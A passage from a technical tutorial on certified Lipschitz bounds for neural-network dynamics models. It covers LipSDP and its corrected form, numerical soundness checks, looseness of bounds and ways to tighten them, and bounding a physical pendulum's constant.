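ρδᵀδ − 2qᵀTW₁δ + qᵀ(2T − W₂ᵀW₂)q ≥ 0.

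A quadratic expression like this is never negative exactly when its symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which mathematicians write as ⪰ 0:

```
[   ρI          −W₁ᵀT      ]
[  −TW₁      2T − W₂ᵀW₂    ]   ⪰ 0
```

The weights are known, and the unknowns ρ and λᵢ appear only linearly. Finding the smallest ρ for which suitable multipliers exist is therefore a *semidefinite program* (SDP), a convex optimization problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard software solves SDPs of moderate size efficiently.

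The matrix condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result is generally an upper bound and not the Lipschitz constant itself, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes. The bound also does not depend on the biases, so it holds for every choice of them.

LipSDP's smallest bound never exceeds the norm product. Setting every multiplier to ‖W₂‖² and ρ to ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖² satisfies the matrix condition and gives the norm product as the bound, so minimizing over ρ and the multipliers cannot give a larger one. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives the corresponding choice for any number of layers.

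The slope limits must match the activation function. For slopes between α and β, the inequality for one neuron becomes (qᵢ − αpᵢ)(βpᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0. GELU's slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13, so a certificate that assumes slopes between 0 and 1 is invalid for a network that uses it. GELU is an exception to the statement by Fazlyab and colleagues that all activation functions used in deep learning have slopes of at least zero.

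### Several hidden layers

The same argument works for ℓ hidden layers. Let q₀ = δ, and let q_k be the change in the outputs of hidden layer k. The neurons of that layer receive a change of W_k q_{k−1}, so with a diagonal matrix T_k of non-negative multipliers,

2q_kᵀT_k(W_k q_{k−1} − q_k) ≥ 0.

Adding up these inequalities for all the layers and requiring ρ‖q₀‖² − ‖W_{ℓ+1}q_ℓ‖² to be at least the sum leads to the matrix condition

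```
[  ρI       −W₁ᵀT₁      0         …          0                 ]
[ −T₁W₁      2T₁      −W₂ᵀT₂      …          0                 ]
[  0       −T₂W₂       2T₂        ⋱          ⋮                 ]
[  ⋮          ⋮         ⋱         ⋱       −W_ℓᵀT_ℓ             ]
[  0          0         …      −T_ℓW_ℓ    2T_ℓ − W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} ]   ⪰ 0
```

Each layer's inequality involves only that layer and the one before it, so all other blocks are zero. The program has one multiplier per hidden neuron, and the computation needed to solve it grows quickly with the size of the network.

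### An example by hand

Consider the function

g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays at 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Written as a network, it has two hidden neurons, input weights (1, 1), biases (0, −1) and output weights (1, −1). Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the norm product is 2.

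For LipSDP, give both neurons the same multiplier λ. The condition becomes

```
[  ρ       −λ        −λ     ]
[ −λ     2λ − 1       1     ]
[ −λ        1      2λ − 1   ]   ⪰ 0
```

Multiplying this matrix by the vector (0, 1, −1) gives (2λ − 2) times the same vector, so 2λ − 2 is an eigenvalue and λ must be at least 1. The vector (a, 1, 1) gives the quadratic expression ρa² − 4λa + 4λ, which is non-negative for every a exactly when ρ ≥ λ. The smallest ρ is therefore 1, and LipSDP returns √1 = 1, the exact constant. Unequal multipliers cannot give a smaller bound.

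With λ = ρ = 1, the certificate reduces to an identity that anyone can check by multiplying it out:

δ² − (q₁ − q₂)² = (δ − q₁ − q₂)² + 2q₁(δ − q₁) + 2q₂(δ − q₂).

The first term on the right is a square, and the neurons' inequalities make the other two nonnegative. The right-hand side is therefore never negative, so the change in the network's output, |q₁ − q₂|, is at most |δ|.

The norm product is 2 because it covers the second layer's worst case, in which one neuron's output rises while the other's falls. That cannot happen here, since both neurons receive the same change and neither reverses its sign.

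### A correction to the 2019 paper

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as in the derivation above, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer. LipSDP-Network, which they presented as the most accurate, adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons i and j. It relies on the inequality

(qᵢ − qⱼ)((pᵢ − pⱼ) − (qᵢ − qⱼ)) ≥ 0,

which is false. In the hand example, moving from x = 0 to x = 1 changes both neurons' inputs by 1, the first neuron's output by 1 and the second's by 0. The left-hand side is then 1 · (0 − 1) = −1.

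Suppose the program for the hand example uses only the pair's multiplier and sets it to 1. Both neurons always receive the same change, so δ drops out of the pair's inequality, and the matrix condition holds for every positive ρ. LipSDP-Network would then "certify" a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to zero for a function whose constant is 1.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) reported the error in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Their counterexample is a network of the same kind, tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which resembles a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The pairwise multiplier again allows arbitrarily small bounds. They also disproved the underlying lemma, using two ReLUs, one whose input changes from −1.5 to 0 and one whose input changes from 0 to 1. The expression that should be non-negative equals −3 (the paper prints −2, but only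 the sign matters).

One step of the lemma's proof is wrong. If two neurons have the same activation function, the line joining their points on its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. But LipSDP requires a statement about how much each neuron's output changes, so the proof shifts the activation function to start at each neuron's own input. Neurons with different inputs then have different shifted functions, and their points no longer lie on one graph.

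In the original paper, Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the bounds with all multipliers almost coincided with a simple lower estimate, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. In the hand example this estimate is 1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0, and the invalid program's bound also approaches 0. Agreement with this estimate is therefore not evidence that a bound is accurate, or even valid.

The derivation with diagonal matrices T is unaffected, and so are LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, the two versions that the 2019 paper compared with other methods on trained networks.

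Recent papers generally use the valid form, but not all of them mention the correction. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) explains that it restricts T to diagonal matrices to avoid the reported counterexamples. Syed and Hu also require diagonal multipliers, as does the general lemma in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026). The survey by Luo and colleagues prints the diagonal set but credits it to the 2019 lemma, which contains the disproved version, and its account of LipSDP does not mention the counterexample.

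### From a solver's output to a proof

The theorem behind LipSDP guarantees that √ρ is an upper bound provided the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. An SDP solver works with rounded numbers and stops once it satisfies this condition to within a tolerance. The best solution lies on the boundary of what the condition allows, so even a tiny error can violate it. In the hand example, a solver might return ρ = 1 and λ = 0.99999999. The matrix then has an eigenvalue of −0.00000002, so the theorem no longer applies.

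The engineer can fix this by using the solver's multipliers as a suggestion and recomputing the bound. A theorem by Syed and Hu shows how. Divide the returned multipliers by ρ to get diagonal matrices Λ₁ to Λ_ℓ, set M₁ = I, and compute

M_{k+1} = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k

for each hidden layer in turn. If all these matrices are positive definite (all eigenvalues above zero) and the Λ_k have positive diagonal entries, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_{ℓ+1} M_{ℓ+1}⁻¹ W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ. This holds however the multipliers were found, even if the solver stopped early.

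Reducing the multipliers slightly before this calculation leaves room for rounding. In the hand example, Λ₁ = 0.999 · I gives an M₂ with 0.999999 on the diagonal and −0.998001 off it, which is clearly positive definite. The bound is then √(1/0.999), or about 1.0005. This is 0.05 per cent looser, but the certificate no longer depends on the eighth decimal place.

The check must also account for rounding, because a computed smallest eigenvalue of 10⁻¹⁷ may be only rounding error. The engineer has to show that the computed eigenvalue exceeds the largest possible rounding error, or do the calculation in exact fractions.

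The norm product needs no solver, but software often underestimates its factors. The usual method is *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and Wᵀ until it points in the direction that W stretches most. Until then, the measured stretch is below the spectral norm. Suppose the two largest singular values of a matrix are 1 and 0.99, and the starting vector consists of equal parts of the two corresponding singular directions. After ten rounds the estimate is 0.996. Ten such layers give a product of about 0.961 instead of 1, so the supposed upper bound is 4 per cent too low.

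The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes this as a design-level problem that affects several certification methods, and names *Gram iteration* as a remedy. Gram iteration starts with WᵀW and squares the matrix repeatedly. At each stage, the appropriate root of the sum of the squared entries gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. If W's only non-zero singular values are 1 and 0.99, the fifth matrix gives a bound of 1.0066, and the tenth gives a bound that exceeds the true norm of 1 by less than 10⁻¹².

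Programming errors can do more damage than either method's inaccuracy. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined published software that uses Lipschitz constants to certify image classifiers. The software certifies an image if it calculates that no change of a given size to the image could undo the winning class's lead. They took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer. This barely affects the true Lipschitz constants, but a bug made the software compute very small ones. The software reported that 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust, but they found changes within the certified size that fooled the classifier on 8,682 of the certified images.

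They also found that rounding could make the software return a constant of zero for networks with very small weights. Their replacement computes the norm product by Gram iteration, using exact fractions. They used the program verifier Dafny to prove that the code does what the theorem requires.

Even a correct constant describes the network in exact arithmetic, whereas a robot's computer rounds every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that the rounded network is not a Lipschitz function at all, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the output. If that distance is at most η throughout the region, two outputs of the rounded network differ by at most

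L · ‖x − y‖ + 2η,

and a safety filter can include the extra term in its margin.

For ordinary networks, η is tiny. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found no test image for which rounding invalidated a certificate at the standard perturbation size. But an adversary can make η large without changing L. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. L stayed the same because biases do not enter the norm product, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. But the rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, and the search found 24 false certificates among the 9,549 issued by Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier.

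Large offsets also occur without an adversary. A mobile robot may record its position as a map coordinate of five million metres, and the common 32-bit floating-point format can represent numbers of that size only in steps of half a metre. Measuring position from a nearby reference point avoids the problem.

Exact fractions are too slow for large networks, so Murray also runs Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, with a proof that the result is never below the true norm. This theory was checked with a proof assistant, but the experiments use a separate Python implementation that has no such proof. Both certifiers use the norm product, so an engineer who prefers LipSDP's tighter bound has to do the corresponding checks on the multipliers.

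### What the number certifies

A bound that passes these checks is at least the Lipschitz constant of g, for these weights and in exact arithmetic. The calculation uses the weights, any rescaling of the data and the slope limits of the activation functions, but not the log. The certificate would therefore be just as valid if a faulty sensor had corrupted the training data or if the engineer installed the network on a different robot.

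A safety proof can use this number wherever it needs the constant of g, for example to limit how fast two predicted trajectories move apart. But the number doesn't limit how the machine itself behaves, for the reasons given in the first section, so the engineer still has to bound the constant of f or f − g separately.

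## How loose certified bounds are and how to tighten them

A certified upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant can be valid but too large to use. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives an extreme example in which a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons has a norm product of about 3 × 10¹⁰. A filter using that bound would have to allow for the prediction moving by 30 units when the state changes by one billionth. The norm of the network's gradient at the centre of the region studied was 0.0015.

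### Measuring the gap

The true constant lies between the largest gradient norm that a search has found and the certified bound. The ratio of the bound to that norm therefore limits how loose the bound can be. If the ratio is 3, the bound is at most three times the true constant. But a high ratio can also result from a poor search. The 0.0015 above was measured at a single point, so it provides little information about how steep the network is elsewhere.

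A search for the largest gradient can make a certified bound look much looser than it is. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, computed exact constants for small networks, including one with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons. Its exact constant is 4.23, and a bound of the LipSDP type gave 4.70, which is 11 per cent too large. Evaluating the gradient at five million grid points gave a largest norm of only 1.629, which made the bound look almost three times too large. Such a comparison can't invalidate a certificate, but it can lead an engineer to reject a good one. The search did poorly because five million points in 11 dimensions amount to only about four values per axis. Adaptive sampling, like that of Nazarov and colleagues, uses the same number of points better.

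Splittgerber trained networks on three public datasets and compared their exact Lipschitz constants with the certified bounds. The MaxMin activation takes values in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Activation | Norm product | SDP bound | Exact | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 12–12 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 s |
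| Wine, 12–12 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine, 24–24 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6.3 min |
| Abalone, 16–16 | ReLU | 14.27 | no valid value | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone, 16–16 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 min |
| Bike sharing, 20–16–8 | ReLU | 30,848 | no valid value | 10,802 | 10.9 h |

The norm product is 1.3 to 3.4 times the exact constant. The SDP bound is within about 11 per cent of the exact constant in three of four cases and almost twice the exact constant in the fourth.

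Two entries are missing because Splittgerber mostly ran LipSDP on ReLU networks in its "network" version, which relies on a false inequality. On the bike-sharing data that version returned 5,895, little more than half the exact constant. On the smaller wine network it returned 1.30, although a valid bound must be at least 1.74. Splittgerber describes its result on the abalone data, 11.22, as almost exact, but that result is not a certified bound because the method can return values below the true constant.

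Gaps multiply across layers, so if each layer contributes a factor of 2, 30 layers contribute a factor of about a billion. Kuang and colleagues cite published gaps for the norm product ranging from about 100 to more than 10²⁰. A dynamics model with two or three hidden layers should have a gap much closer to those in the table than to these figures.

### Where the looseness comes from

LipSDP does not use the biases. The network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) from the previous section has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and LipSDP returns 1. Without the bias of −1, the network becomes relu(x) − relu(x), which is zero for every x and so has a Lipschitz constant of 0. LipSDP still returns 1, because the weights are the same. Any bound calculated from the weights alone has to hold for both networks, so a better solver would not lower it.

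Kuang and colleagues extend this example to d neurons whose output weights alternate between −1 and 1. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel and the constant is zero. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the constant is d/2. LipSDP therefore cannot go below d/2 for either network, and the norm product is d for both. Perfect cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation is common enough to matter. Whether two neurons with opposite signs are steep at the same inputs, and so cancel, depends only on their biases.

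The norm product also ignores whether successive layers stretch the same directions. Suppose the first layer multiplies the two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, with ReLUs in between. The network outputs relu(x₁) and relu(x₂), so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but each weight matrix has norm 10 and the product is 100. LipSDP returns 1 because it has a separate multiplier for each neuron, and these can undo the scaling.

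A global bound also covers inputs that never occur. A model of the corridor robot may be very steep at 300 metres per second, which would raise the global bound even though the robot never exceeds 3. Similarly, the norm product allows for inputs that a neuron inside the network never receives. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = relu(1000x) followed by z = relu(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always zero and so is its Lipschitz constant, yet the norm product is a million.

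### Rescaling and closed formulas

The improvement that takes the least computation uses the fact that relu(ax) = a · relu(x) for any positive a. The engineer can divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a and multiply its outgoing weights by a. The network still computes the same function, but its norm product changes, so an optimiser can look for the factors that make the product smallest. Every set of factors gives a valid bound, so the result holds even if the optimiser stops early.

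Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The norm product gave a bound of 26.78. Rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE, a layer-by-layer version of LipSDP, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling thus achieved 54 per cent of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. The rescaled bound is also valid for activations such as tanh. The rescaled weights then describe a different network, but the scaling factors still cancel in the original network's Jacobian.

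Closed formulas for LipSDP's multipliers are the next step up. The recursion that the previous section used to check a solver's output accepts any positive diagonal matrix Λ_k with

Λ_k⁻¹ ≻ ½ W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ,

where ≻ means that the difference has only positive eigenvalues. One way to satisfy this is to take a multiple of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix on the right. Another adds up the absolute entries in each of its rows, which is cheaper. Syed and Hu derived several such formulas and recommend computing all of them and keeping the smallest bound, which is legitimate because each one is valid.

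On four digit classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, the best of the new formulas gave bounds 3 to 8 per cent tighter than an earlier one, ECLipsE-Fast. On a random network of 100 layers with 100 neurons each, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. The row-sum formula gave the tightest bound on that network, although it had been worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four classifiers. These gains are small, but the formulas need no SDP solver, so they suit large networks and bounds that have to be recomputed often.

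### Solving LipSDP layer by layer

LipSDP chooses the multipliers of all layers in one large program. ECLipsE instead solves a small program for each layer, involving only two neighbouring weight matrices, and then passes a matrix M to the next layer. M defines a way of measuring changes in the layer's output. It is chosen so that a change never grows as it passes through the layer, when measured with the previous matrix before the layer and with M after it. Applying this guarantee layer by layer, from the input to the last layer, gives the bound.

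ECLipsE's computing time grows in proportion to the network's depth, but its bound can be looser than LipSDP's because it fixes each layer's multipliers before taking most of the later layers into account. Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random networks with up to 70 layers and 120 neurons per layer. Ordinary LipSDP exceeded their 60-minute limit, so they split the networks into blocks of ten layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds, which brings back some of the norm product's looseness. ECLipsE's bounds were about as tight as those of the split version.

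For a dynamics model with two or three small hidden layers, LipSDP is usually practical to run, so there is little reason to accept a looser bound. ECLipsE is meant for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani's newer software also checks the matrix condition at every layer and switches to a simpler method if the solver's answer fails the check. This removes one of the errors that can invalidate a certificate.

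### Local bounds

A bound for a limited region can use the biases. If the value arriving at a neuron changes by at most ℓ per unit change in the network's input, then within a ball of inputs of radius r it stays within ℓ · r of its value at the centre. When ℓ · r is 1.5, a ReLU that receives 2 at the centre stays on throughout the ball, with slope 1, and one that receives −2 stays off, with slope 0. Only neurons whose range of received values includes zero still need the full interval of slopes from 0 to 1.

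*Bound propagation* carries such ranges through the network layer by layer. Xu and Sivaranjani combine it with ECLipsE. The bound for the first layers limits the values that can reach the next layer, which narrows the range of slopes there and gives a smaller bound for the layers after that.

On the 30-layer network, the local bounds fell by many orders of magnitude as the region shrank. The most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, a faster one at 1/125, and both approached 0.0015, the gradient norm at the centre. Since the true constant cannot be below that gradient norm, the bounds for the smallest regions are nearly exact. On a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, the average certified radius (the size of change to an image that provably cannot alter its label) was 6.14 times as large with local bounds as with the global norm product. Part of this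 gain comes from replacing the norm product with an SDP rather than from using local bounds.

Implementing the paper's formula for tanh could give a bound that is too small. The paper's general rule, to take the largest slope anywhere in the neuron's range, is correct, but the tanh formula uses the slope at the endpoint closer to zero. For a range from −1 to 2, the formula gives 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1.

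Kuang and colleagues point out that bound propagation gives little useful information about a large region unless the region is subdivided. An engineer can divide it into boxes, bound the Lipschitz constant on each box and take the largest bound, which holds for the whole region if that region is convex. But halving every axis of a 12-dimensional region already gives 4,096 boxes.

CLEVER also works locally. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) mentions it while discussing upper bounds, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that CLEVER gives no formal certificate.

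### Polynomial optimisation and exact methods

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant is at most the largest value of

uᵀ W₂ diag(s) W₁ v

over all vectors u and v of length 1 and all slopes s between 0 and 1. This expression is a polynomial in the entries of u, s and v. Finding its exact maximum is hard, but there are standard sequences of semidefinite programs that give smaller and smaller upper bounds on it, at rapidly growing cost. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher took this route in 2020, and Xu and Sivaranjani list it among the methods for the norm that takes the largest absolute entry. It suits small networks with few connections, when LipSDP is too loose and an exact method too slow. As written, the polynomial ignores the biases too, so the engineer has to add constraints that tie the slopes to the inputs.

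*Branch and bound* finds the exact constant by splitting the region. For example, in relu(x) − relu(x) on the interval from −1 to 1, each neuron's slope can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the slope of the difference can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the first bound is 1. Splitting the interval at zero fixes both neurons' slopes at 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the slope of the difference is 0 on each side. The constant is therefore 0, which LipSDP could not establish.

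Splittgerber's algorithm, which extends an earlier one for ReLU networks, does this for any piecewise linear network. It keeps a list of subregions with an upper bound for each. At every step it takes the subregion with the largest bound and splits it according to the state of one undecided neuron. It discards a subregion once its bound is below a gradient norm already found elsewhere. The user can stop the algorithm at any time, and the largest remaining bound is still valid.

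The running time is hard to predict. The computation took about six minutes for the wine network with two layers of 24 MaxMin neurons, but had not finished after 12 hours for the ReLU version. For the bike-sharing network, it took almost 11 hours with ReLUs and had not finished after 24 hours with MaxMin. Computing the constant over a smaller region is much faster. For the wine network with MaxMin neurons, restricting every input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time to 5 seconds and lowered the constant from 4.23 to 3.32.

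Kuang and colleagues also count mixed-integer programming among the exponential-time methods. It represents each ReLU with a binary variable and uses a general-purpose solver on the whole problem. Jordan and Dimakis used it to compute exact local constants in non-Euclidean norms. Both approaches make sense for a small model whose weights are final, when a tighter constant would reduce the amount of expensive data needed, but they are far too slow to repeat during training.

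### Training the network to have a small constant

Instead of analysing a finished network, the designer can build one whose bound is small from the start. One way is to use weight matrices that never stretch a vector. Luo and colleagues describe several constructions. The Cayley transform, for instance, turns any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into

(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹,

which preserves the length of every vector. Training can then adjust B freely. Another method, Björck orthogonalisation, only approaches such a matrix through repeated corrections. After a finite number of them the norm may still be slightly above 1, so the engineer has to compute it before relying on it.

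The choice of activation also affects how loose the norm-product bound is. A ReLU network can represent |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x), but its norm product is 2, while the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Splittgerber cites a proof that no ReLU network with a norm product below 2 can represent |x|. A MaxMin network can represent it with a norm product of 1. It applies MaxMin to x/√2 and −x/√2, subtracts the smaller output from the larger and divides by √2, so both weight matrices have norm 1.

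The designer can also add a penalty to the training loss. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* penalises a bound based on LipSDP, for networks with one hidden layer. Kuang and colleagues penalise the plain norm product, strengthening the penalty when the product is above a target and weakening it when the product is below. A network can usually represent nearly the same function with many different weights, so training can find weights for which the norm product is tight. Kuang and colleagues also use an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of each value, which preserves the length of small changes. One of their final networks still exceeded its target by 0.23 per cent, so the certificate has to come from a bound computed after training, not from the target.

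In their experiments, a tighter limit on the Lipschitz constant also made the training fit worse. On handwritten digits, the best training loss was about 3 × 10⁻⁴ with a limit of 10, and 8 × 10⁻⁹ with a limit of 100. Test accuracy hardly suffered, staying between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent for all methods and limits. But a classifier only has to put the right label first, whereas a dynamics model has to predict numbers, so a worse fit directly increases its training error e.

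A second experiment is closer to that situation. The networks had to compress and reconstruct images, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a learned norm. Most constrained networks did no better than principal component analysis, a linear method. The cosine–sine network's training error was 12 to 24 per cent lower, so some of the other networks' error comes from their architecture rather than the limit on the constant.

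For learning dynamics, Kuang and colleagues recommend a limit of 1, because predictions then stay stable over many steps. This suits a machine that settles by itself, but not the corridor robot. If two copies of the robot coast at speeds that differ by 1 metre per second, the gap between them grows by 10 centimetres every step, indefinitely. If the dynamics had a constant of 1 or less in some norm, the distance between their states could never grow in that norm. The robot's constant is therefore above 1 in every norm and choice of units, and a model limited to 1 must get the coasting wrong. It is safer to keep the known part, here the current state and the distance covered in one step, outside the constrained network. If that part has a constant of 1.05 and the network is limited to 0.1, the whole model has a constant of at most 1.15.

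Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the model g does not make the constant of f − g small, so the designer should compare ε = L · b + e with and without the limit before adopting it.

### Networks without a global constant

Some architectures have no finite global Lipschitz constant, regardless of training, usually because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The model of Knuth and colleagues, g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, is an example unless g₁ is constant. Its slope in x includes the slope of g₁ times u, so it grows without limit as u grows. On a real machine the actuators limit u, so the constant is finite.

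The dot-product attention in transformers multiplies inputs in the same way. Consider the smallest possible case, two inputs x and y that are single numbers. For the first position, attention computes the scores x · x and x · y, turns them into two weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of x and y. At x = 0 both weights are one half, and the slope of the output with respect to x is

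1/2 + y²/4.

This is 25.5 for y = 10 and about 2,500 for y = 100. The output always lies between x and y, but a very small change in the inputs can switch the weights from one input to the other.

If x and y both lie between −R and R, the slope in x is at most 1 + 1.5R². Bounding the inputs therefore restores a finite Lipschitz constant, though it grows with the square of the range. An engineer can enforce the range by clipping the inputs before they reach the network. Clipping has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the clipped network has a finite global constant. Rescaling the inputs to a smaller range helps less than the formula suggests, because the bound has to include the rescaling factor.

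### What looseness costs in data

Suppose a filter can tolerate a model error of m between data points, the largest training error is e, and the engineer's value for the constant of f − g is κ times the true constant L. From ε = L · b + e, every point of the region must then lie within

b = (m − e) / (κ · L)

of a data point. Filling a d-dimensional region takes a number of points proportional to (1/b)^d, so the overestimate multiplies the amount of data by κ^d, whatever m and e are:

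| Overestimate κ | 3 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 11 | 130 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 27 | 729 | 531,441 |

With the quadrotor figures used earlier (m = 0.1, e = 0.02 and L = 0.216), b is 0.37 for the exact constant and 0.185 for a bound twice as large. Halving b in 12 dimensions takes 4,096 times as much data. Better training cannot make up for this, because even zero training error would raise m − e only from 0.08 to 0.1, which offsets a κ of at most 1.25.

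A loose Lipschitz bound on the model g affects κ only if the engineer bounds the Lipschitz constant of f − g by adding the constants of f and g. If those constants are equal, and the bound for f is exact but the bound for g is three times too large, the sum doubles.

The effect is more direct if the barrier function is a neural network, as in the work of Mulagaleti and Del Prete. Their sample spacing is inversely proportional to the barrier's Lipschitz constant, so κ is the ratio of the bound used to the exact constant. For the smaller ReLU network for the wine data, this ratio was 3.37 for the norm product and 1.06 for LipSDP. With the same ratios, a system with six states would require κ⁶ times as many samples as with the exact constant, which is about 1,460 times as many for the norm product and 1.4 times as many for LipSDP. Splittgerber reports that computing the LipSDP bound for the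 wine network took 27 seconds.

More data does not help once the bound on the Lipschitz constant is too loose. In the trusted domain of Knuth and colleagues, the Lipschitz constant L of f − g must be below 1, and each ball must have a radius above e/(1 − L), where e is the training error. With L = 0.216, the radius must exceed 1.3e. Overestimating L by a factor of 4 raises this to 7.4e, and at a factor of about 4.6 the estimate reaches 1 and no radius is large enough.

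## Bounding the constant of the physical system

A certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the learned model g leaves the model error f − g unbounded. An engineer who also has a bound for the true dynamics f can combine the two. Between any two points, f − g changes by the change in f minus the change in g, so the triangle inequality gives

L(f − g) ≤ L(f) + L(g),

where L(·) stands for the Lipschitz constant of the function in brackets.

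This bound is usually very loose. Suppose f has constant 1.3 and the network g matches it exactly. Then g also has constant 1.3, and the error is zero everywhere, so its constant is 0. But the sum of the two constants is 2.6, far above the limit of 1 for the trusted domain of Knuth and colleagues. The sum also requires a bound on the constant of f, which has to come from knowledge about the machine.

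### A pendulum

Physics can supply that bound if the engineer knows the equations of motion. Take a pendulum 1 metre long with a motor at its pivot. Its state consists of the angle θ, which is zero when the pendulum hangs straight down, and the angular velocity ω. Gravity contributes an angular acceleration of −9.81 sin θ, where 9.81 is the gravitational acceleration divided by the length. With a time step of 0.05 seconds and the simplest integration rule, the Euler step, the next state is

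θ⁺ = θ + 0.05ω
ω⁺ = ω − 0.4905 sin θ + (the motor's contribution).

For a fixed motor command, the Jacobian with respect to the state is

```
[       1            0.05 ]
[ −0.4905 cos θ       1   ]
```

A 2×2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries a and b, where ab is at most 1, has spectral norm (√(4 + (a − b)²) + |a + b|)/2. For the upright pendulum, cos θ is −1, so a = 0.05, b = 0.4905 and the norm is 1.294. For the hanging pendulum it is 1.256. The norm is a convex function of cos θ, so no angle in between gives a value above the larger of these, and the Lipschitz constant is about 1.29.

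Over 20 steps (one second), a difference between the real and the predicted state can then grow by a factor of 1.294²⁰, or about 174. Much of this growth comes from the choice of units. If the engineer divides the velocity by √9.81 (about 3.13), the off-diagonal entries become 0.1566 and −0.1566 cos θ. The largest norm falls to 1.157, and the growth factor over 20 steps falls to about 18. Converting the result back to the original units can multiply this factor by another 3.13, for a total of about 57, a third of the original figure.

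No other norm gives a smaller constant over all angles, because near the upright position a small deviation whose angle and rescaled velocity are equal keeps its direction and grows by a factor of 1.157 at every step in any norm. The engineer can get a smaller constant by restricting the region. While the pendulum stays within 60 degrees of hanging straight down, the constant is 1.046 in the rescaled units, which limits growth over 20 steps to a factor of about 2.5.

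Now suppose the engineer knows the length only to within 10 per cent. The coefficient 9.81 could then be anything from 8.92 to 10.9, and the bound has to use 10.9:

| Unit of velocity | Length | Constant per step | Growth over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radians per second | 1 m | 1.29 | 174 |
| Divided by √9.81 | 1 m | 1.16 | 18 |
| Radians per second | 0.9 to 1.1 m | 1.33 | 290 |
| Divided by √9.81 | 0.9 to 1.1 m | 1.17 | 21 |

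The uncertainty raises the growth factor by 67 per cent in the original units but by only 16 per cent in the rescaled ones.

These are constants of the Euler step, which only approximates a real pendulum. In 0.05 seconds, small deviations of a frictionless pendulum near the upright position grow by a factor of up to e^0.1566, or 1.170, slightly more than the Euler step's 1.157. The derivation therefore underestimates the pendulum's constant, although every step of it is correct. To avoid this, the engineer can bound the rate of change F in continuous time. If F has Lipschitz constant L_F, deviations grow by a factor of at most e^(L_F·T) in time T. For the 1-metre pendulum, L_F is √9.81 in the rescaled units, so the bound is 1.170 per step and about 23 over a second. Effects that the equations leave out, such as a flexible rod, can still make the true constant larger.

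### Finding the largest slope by computer

The Jacobian norm of a machine with many states is hard to maximise by hand. In *Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Parameterization Using Interval-Based Global Optimization*, Nugroho, Taha and Hoang (2020) point out that hand derivations can give far too large a constant, while an ordinary search over points can miss the maximum and give a constant that is too small. They use *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if θ lies between 0 and 1 radian, cos θ lies between 0.54 and 1.

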